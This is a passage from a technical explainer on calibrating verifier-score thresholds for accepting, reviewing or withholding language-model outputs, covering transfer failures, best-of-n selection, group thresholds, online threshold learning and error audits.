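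In 45 of the 72 combinations of model, benchmark and signal, the model's base error rate on the new task was above the target. The error among accepted traces exceeded the target in 40 of those 45, by up to 28 percentage points. In the remaining 27 combinations, the new task was easier, and the error among accepted traces never exceeded the target.

The 27 successes are weak evidence that thresholds transfer, because accepting every trace would also have met the target on those tasks. Across all 72 combinations, the median error rate among accepted traces was 94% of the new task's base error rate. At that ratio, 15.8% of accepted traces in the running example would be wrong instead of 5.4%. The thresholds barely separated good traces from bad ones on the new tasks, so meeting the target depended mostly on how difficult the new task was.

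Reusing a threshold on a new task can also reduce coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) set thresholds for a 10% error target on MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge test, and applied them to the science questions of ARC-Challenge. Llama-3.1-8B answered 28.8% of the questions, compared with about 70% when its threshold was set on ARC-Challenge itself. For two other small models, the transferred thresholds accepted no answers.

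The remedy was a modest number of new labels:

| Labels from the new task | Coverage, new labels only | Coverage, old and new labels pooled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0% | 32.7% |
| 50 | 27.7% | 33.7% |
| 100 | 55.9% | 35.8% |
| 250 | 68.2% | 38.6% |
| 500 | 70.4% | 41.7% |

With δ = 5%, a 10% error target needs at least 29 error-free accepted answers, so 25 labels were too few. With 100 or more labels, adding the old data only reduced coverage. The guarantee also no longer holds for the new task after pooling, because most of the pooled labels come from the old data.

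### A new model, prompt or verifier

A cutoff is set on one verifier's score scale, and updating the verifier can change that scale. In the running example, a raw cutoff of 0.95 accepts bands A and B. If a new version of the verifier gives band C a score of 0.96 instead of 0.90, the same cutoff also accepts band C. Selective error then rises from 5.4% to 10.9%, even though the new version may rank traces in the same order as the old one.

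Changing the prompt can invalidate a threshold, just as changing the model can. Salem and colleagues set a threshold for Qwen3-4B with a standard prompt, which gave an error of 7.3% among accepted answers. When they kept that threshold but used a prompt that asked for explicit reasoning steps, the error rose to 20.3%, twice the target. A new threshold lowered the error to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. A more formal wording of the standard prompt barely changed the error, which was 7.8%. An operator can't tell from the wording alone whether a new prompt will affect the error, so every new prompt needs at least a small labelled test.

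### Choosing outputs by the score that later admits them

Many systems generate several traces for each problem and keep the one with the highest verifier score, a method called *best-of-n*. If the operator compares that score with a threshold calibrated on single traces, the threshold is too lenient, because generating *n* traces gives *n* chances for a wrong one to score high by luck.

In the running example, a wrong trace has a 22.6% chance of landing in band A or B. If all eight traces for a problem are wrong and their scores are independent, the chance that at least one lands in band A or B is 1 − 0.774⁸, or 87%. If the model got every trace right on some problems and every trace wrong on the rest, selective error would rise from 5.4% to 15.0%. This is an extreme case, because on most problems the model succeeds some of the time, and extra traces then also raise the chance of finding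 a correct one.

Balaji measured both effects on two models with 4 billion parameters. The tests used 149 and 243 GSM8K problems that were not used to train the verifier signals, with 32 traces for each problem. Balaji calibrated a threshold on ordinary single traces from half of the problems, then applied it to the best of up to 32 traces for each problem in the other half. The targets were 16% for Qwen3.5-4B and 10% for Qwen3-4B.

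| Model | Signal | Error ÷ target, single traces | Error ÷ target, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Probe | 0.87 | 1.52 |
| Qwen3-4B | Word probabilities | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Word probabilities | 0.92 | 1.25 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Probe | 0.70 | 0.69 |

In the worst case, about 15% of accepted traces were wrong, against a target of 10%. The exact error rates are uncertain because they cover only the draws in which the procedure returned a threshold, which were 3% to 14% of the total. Counting all draws hid the problem. Most draws accepted nothing, so the share with an error above the target never passed 5.6%, within the 10% allowance.

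When a score is weak, using it to choose from more candidates can make the chosen answers worse. With the probe on Qwen3-4B, the accuracy of the selected trace peaked when choosing between two traces, then fell by 3.3 percentage points as more were added. With the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, the only pairing in which the error stayed well below the target, accuracy rose steadily by 7.7 points.

The fix is to calibrate on selected traces. For each calibration problem, the operator generates *n* traces, keeps the one with the highest score and labels only that one. Calibration traces and future traces then go through the same selection, so the proof applies again. However, when the best of 32 traces was kept, mean coverage fell to 0.5% or less in three of the four pairings. In the fourth, the probe on Qwen3.5-4B, coverage rose from 9% to 22% because selection had cut the share of wrong answers to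 12%, below the target.

A system that retries until an output passes the threshold also selects outputs by score, so the calibration set has to record the whole procedure, including the number of attempts.

### Averages that hide a failing group

A bound on selective error limits the average error over all accepted traces. Suppose the 700 accepted traces in the running example include 560 on algebra, with 10 wrong, and 140 on geometry, with 28 wrong. The average error is still 5.4%, but the rate is 1.8% on algebra and 20% on geometry, so a geometry student faces almost four times the reported risk. If geometry later grows from a fifth of the accepted traces to half, the average doubles to 10.9%, even though the error rate in each subject stays the same.

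Salem and colleagues tested the effect of a change in question difficulty on ARC-Challenge. They calibrated a single threshold on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then raised the share of hard questions to half. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the 10% target in 47% of trials for Qwen3-4B and 32% for Llama-3.1-8B. When they used a separate threshold for each difficulty level, neither model exceeded the target in any trial.

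Some of that contrast arises because they defined difficulty by the model's own confidence score. When they used another model's score, the single threshold still failed in 31% to 39% of trials and the separate thresholds in 2% to 7%. Even without a change in the mix, the single threshold failed in 9% to 11% of trials. Many of the failures were small, since Qwen3-4B's average error after the mix changed was 9.9%.

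Separate thresholds have two drawbacks. Each group needs enough labels of its own, and with many groups the chance that at least one threshold is bad adds up. Their method, hierarchical group-conditional conformal risk control, tries to deal with both. (Despite the name, it uses the Clopper-Pearson limit, not the average guarantee usually called conformal risk control.) It works as follows:

1. Arrange the groups in a tree, with all cases at the top, subjects below and levels of difficulty within each subject. Leave out groups with fewer than 30 labelled cases.
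2. Divide δ by the number of groups. With five groups and δ = 5%, each gets 1%.
3. Starting from the smallest groups, find the loosest cutoff whose upper limit on the error is within the target.
4. Calibrate each larger group only on the cases that its subgroups did not accept, because those are the cases it will receive in use.
5. In use, try the threshold of a case's smallest group, then that of the next larger one. Abstain if the case passes none of them.

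On ARC-Challenge, the error stayed within the 10% target in all 500 trials for Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. Coverage fell from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama. The error among accepted answers was only about 2%, so the method abstained far more often than the target required. On MMLU-Pro, with its 57 subjects, the models answered almost no questions.

The minimum of 30 cases is too low for the method's settings. At a 10% target and a 1% allowance, a group needs at least 44 accepted cases to pass, even with no errors. A group with 30 to 43 cases cannot pass, but including it still reduces the share of δ left for the others.

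The stated guarantee also doesn't account for the search over cutoffs. Dividing δ corrects for the number of groups, but within each group the method tries 100 cutoffs and keeps the loosest that passes. An operator who wants a proven bound for every group should test the cutoffs in each group in a fixed order, as in Learn then Test.

Group thresholds protect only the groups that the operator listed in advance and can recognise in use. They also don't help if the cases within a group get harder for the model.

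### Learning the thresholds in use

All these repairs produce another fixed threshold, which the next change may invalidate. Selective Strong Verification (SSV), the algorithm of Kiyani and colleagues, instead keeps adjusting both thresholds while the system runs. Unlike their two-threshold theorem, the algorithm doesn't require calibrated scores. It also requires no assumption about where the traces come from.

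As before, the two thresholds divide the traces into three regions, and every trace in the middle region gets a strong check. SSV adds a strong check for a small random share of the traces in the two outer regions, and follows the result of that check.

The random checks are necessary because a threshold can otherwise stay wrong indefinitely. Without them, if the verifier becomes overconfident and scores every trace above the upper threshold, the system accepts everything, no one labels anything, and the threshold never moves. The lower threshold would get stuck in the same way if the verifier scored every trace below it.

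After each check, the algorithm updates the thresholds. If the trace was wrong, it changes the accept threshold:

new accept threshold = old + η × (*I* − α)/*q*

Here *I* is 1 if the score was above the accept threshold and 0 if not, α is the target false-accept rate, η is a step size, and *q* is the probability with which the system was going to check this trace. If the trace was correct, the algorithm changes the abstain threshold:

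new abstain threshold = old + η × (β − *J*)/*q*

*J* is 1 if the score was below the abstain threshold and 0 otherwise, and β is the target share of correct traces withheld. Another rule stops the two thresholds from crossing.

Take an accept threshold of 0.80, an abstain threshold of 0.20, both targets at 5%, a step size of 0.01 and random checks on 10% of the traces in the outer regions. A trace scores 0.92, the system happens to check it, and it is wrong. The accept threshold rises by 0.01 × (1 − 0.05)/0.1 = 0.095, to 0.895. Dividing by 0.1 makes this one trace count for ten, because the system checks only one in ten traces like it. The table gives this update and three others, each from the same starting point:

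| Checked trace | Score | Chance of a check | Accept threshold | Abstain threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.92 | 10% | 0.895 | 0.20 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 100% | 0.7995 | 0.20 |
| Correct | 0.10 | 10% | 0.80 | 0.105 |
| Correct | 0.60 | 100% | 0.80 | 0.2005 |

A wrong trace that scores above the accept threshold raises the threshold 19 times as far as any other wrong trace lowers it. These changes cancel out when 5% of wrong traces score above the threshold, because 5 × 19 = 95 × 1. The threshold therefore moves towards the point where the false-accept rate equals the 5% target.

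### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the algorithm's own random choices, the false-accept rate is at most α plus a slack term:

slack = (1 + 2η/*q*)/(η*N*) + √(2 ln(4/δ)/(*Nq*)) + ln(4/δ)/(3*Nq*)

*N* is the number of wrong traces so far and *q* is the lowest probability of a check. The same formula bounds the share of correct traces withheld if *N* is instead the number of correct traces. The bound holds for any stream of traces, even if earlier decisions affect later questions.

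The slack shrinks slowly. With the settings of the example and δ = 5%, it is:

| Wrong traces so far | Total traces, if 16.8% are wrong | Slack | Bound on the false-accept rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 6,000 | 43.1 points | 48.1% |
| 10,000 | about 60,000 | 10.7 points | 15.7% |
| 100,000 | about 600,000 | 3.1 points | 8.1% |

More random checks reduce the slack but take more work. For most operators, the theorem gives reason to expect the thresholds to settle at the right values eventually, but its limit is too loose to use in the first few months.

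It also does not limit selective error, which doubled in the example under "New tasks" while the false-accept rate stayed the same. An operator who has promised users a particular level of selective error has to measure it separately.

The rate is also an average over the whole history. If it was 0% for the first half of the wrong traces and 10% for the second half, the overall rate meets a 5% target even though the current rate is twice that. Because the thresholds depend only on the score, the overall rate can also be on target while the rate for one group is too high, a limitation Kiyani and colleagues acknowledge.

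Retries don't invalidate the bound, because the thresholds are learned from the running system's traces. But the bound only limits errors per trace, and users care about errors per problem. If the false-accept rate is 5% and the model makes five independent attempts at a problem it can't solve, the chance that at least one wrong answer is accepted is about 23%.

### Results on Sudoku and mathematics

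Kiyani and colleagues tested SSV with GPT-4o-mini as the model and DeepSeek-Chat as the verifier. In the Sudoku test, the model filled a four-by-four grid one digit at a time, and the strong check was a program with access to the solution. Running the strong check on every move solved 44.2% of the puzzles, with 5.32 strong checks per puzzle. With both error targets at 1%, SSV solved 43.1% with 2.87 strong checks. Using only the verifier solved 33.6%.

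Most of the gain came from the first few checks. With both targets at 10%, SSV solved 39.0% of puzzles using 1.24 checks per puzzle. At 5%, it solved 42.1% using 2.06. Tightening the targets from 1% to 0.1% added 0.44 checks per puzzle without improving accuracy.

In the mathematics test, the model wrote complete solutions until the system accepted one or the attempts ran out. GPT-4o did the strong check by comparing each answer with the answer key. On the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark, SSV reached 60% accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when every solution got a strong check. This was a 29% reduction in strong checks, compared with 46% on Sudoku. The verifier's AUC was only 0.74 on these problems, compared with 0.88 on an easy set, so more scores fell in the middle region.

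The measured error rates were much closer to their targets than the slack suggests. With 5% targets on the three levels of MATH problems, the rates ended between 4.3% and 5.3%. But the step sizes ranged from 0.001 to 0.05, and the starting thresholds differed between settings. An operator has only one stream and must choose these values before seeing it. The strong checks were also nearly perfect, because they used the answers. If human reviewers pass some wrong traces, the algorithm counts those traces as correct and sets the accept threshold too low.

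### Choosing among several verifiers

Different verifiers may suit easy and hard questions. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, October 2026 preprint) extends SSV to a pool of verifiers with different costs. Its algorithm, OMVV, picks one verifier at random for each response, starting with equal probabilities and gradually favouring verifiers with a low loss. The loss combines the verifier's cost with the squared difference between its score and the result of the strong check.

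Each verifier keeps its own pair of thresholds, updated as in SSV, because the same score can mean different things from different verifiers. A logistic regression computes the score from the verifier's rating and the share of the model's other answers to the question that agree with this one. Hajihashemi and Shen prove a bound on both error rates over the whole pool, again with a slack. They also prove that the total loss exceeds that of the best single verifier by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of responses, so the average excess per response shrinks towards zero.

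They tested two small verifiers, with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, on answers from GPT-4o-mini. Blocks of easy and hard questions alternated, and both error targets were 20%. The table compares OMVV with SSV run on each verifier separately and gives the better of the two SSV results in each column. A strong check costs 1, and the verifiers cost 0.1 and 0.2.

| Data set | Accuracy, SSV | Accuracy, OMVV | False-accept rate, SSV | False-accept rate, OMVV | Cost, SSV | Cost, OMVV |
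|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 69.8% | 73.3% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Logic puzzles | 75.0% | 85.5% | 55.6% | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 80.5% | 83.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| Algebra | 93.8% | 96.7% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 0.27 | 0.26 |

SSV missed its false-accept target on every data set. This is consistent with its theorem, because each stream had at most 3,000 responses, and at that length the theorem's slack can easily be tens of percentage points. An operator with a poor verifier may see similar misses in the first weeks of using SSV. On MATH, the two verifiers gave even wrong answers an average rating of about 0.83.

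OMVV met both targets throughout, including in a MATH test where the difficulty changed with every question. It also routed problems sensibly, using the cheaper verifier with a probability of 55% on easy MATH problems and 19% on hard ones. But the comparison can't show how much of the gain comes from routing, because OMVV also uses the agreement between answers. With verifiers this weak, agreement may well account for most of the gain. An operator with a single verifier could try adding agreement as a signal first.

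When a random check finds that an accepted answer is wrong, OMVV updates its thresholds but still accepts the answer, which is unsuitable for real use. SSV withholds the answer, which is the obvious thing to do if the check's result arrives in time.

### A monitoring routine

An operator who keeps fixed thresholds can use SSV's random checks as an audit. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitoring system based on this idea. The system labels a random sample of recent cases and computes an upper bound on the current error rate. While the bound is within the target, the system runs normally. Once it exceeds the target, the system abstains or hands cases to people, and then returns to an earlier model or retrains.

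They compared this with simpler policies on a stream of tissue images from different hospitals, with an error target of 20%:

| Policy | Safety violations | Recovery time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise an alarm, take no action | 46 | 210 | 3.2 |
| Abstain on uncertain cases only | 14 | 160 | 9.8 |
| Retrain on a fixed schedule | 9 | 96 | 41.5 |
| Act on unlabelled signals, no error limit | 7 | 98 | 18.7 |
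| Act with an error limit from random labels | 0 | 62 | 24.6 |

The ordering was similar on two other image streams. The comparison supports deciding in advance what happens after an alarm and basing that decision on labels. Both habits should carry over to language models, although none of the tests used them.

In an accept, review and abstain system, reviewers already label the traces sent for review, so the audit should draw separate samples from the accepted and the withheld traces. As with the calibration set, these samples have to be random, or weighted if some topics get more audits than others.

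The audit also has to be large enough for a healthy system to pass. Suppose the operator in the running example has an 8% target for selective error and audits 200 accepted traces a week. At the usual error rate, about 11 will be wrong, and the 95% upper limit will be about 9%, so a healthy system would fail. Pooling four weeks of audits, with 43 wrong traces in 800, lowers the limit to 6.9%, but a sudden change then takes longer to show. An operator who checks the limit every week is also more likely to be misled by chance at least once. Lamaakal and colleagues use a wider limit that holds across all the checks together.

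Between audits, figures that need no labels can show where to look:

| Figure to log | Needs labels | What a change may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Shares accepted, reviewed and withheld | No | New tasks, or a shift in the verifier's scale |
| Distribution of verifier scores, by topic | No | New tasks, or an overconfident verifier |
| Mix of topics, trace lengths and attempts per problem | No | A growing group, or more selection by score |
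| Versions of the model, prompt and verifier | No | The calibration set no longer matches the system |
| Selective error in the audit, overall and by group | Yes | The accept threshold is too low |
| Share of correct traces among those withheld | Yes | The abstain threshold is too high |
| Share of planted wrong traces that reviewers catch | Yes | The labels themselves are getting worse |

Figures computed from unlabelled traces can't show that a system is safe, but a jump in one is a reason to label more traces immediately.

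The operator should recalibrate without waiting for an audit after a new version of the model or verifier, a substantial change to the prompt, a new task or user group, or any change in how many attempts the system makes or how it picks among them. Where possible, the operator should run the new version alongside the old one, label a few hundred of its outputs and set the thresholds before releasing it to users. Audit labels can serve as the new calibration set if the audited outputs were sampled at random and were all produced after the change.

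The operator needs a fallback that can be used as soon as an audit fails. Raising the old threshold isn't safe after a change of task, because the score may no longer rank traces correctly. Sending everything to reviewers is safe only if there are enough of them. In the running example, it would raise their load from 200 traces per thousand to at least 900. The operator should therefore decide beforehand which traces to review first, and withhold the rest. If the failure followed an update, restoring the earlier version and its thresholds is usually quicker, provided the tasks haven't also changed. The system should resume accepting outputs unchecked only when fresh labels support a new threshold.
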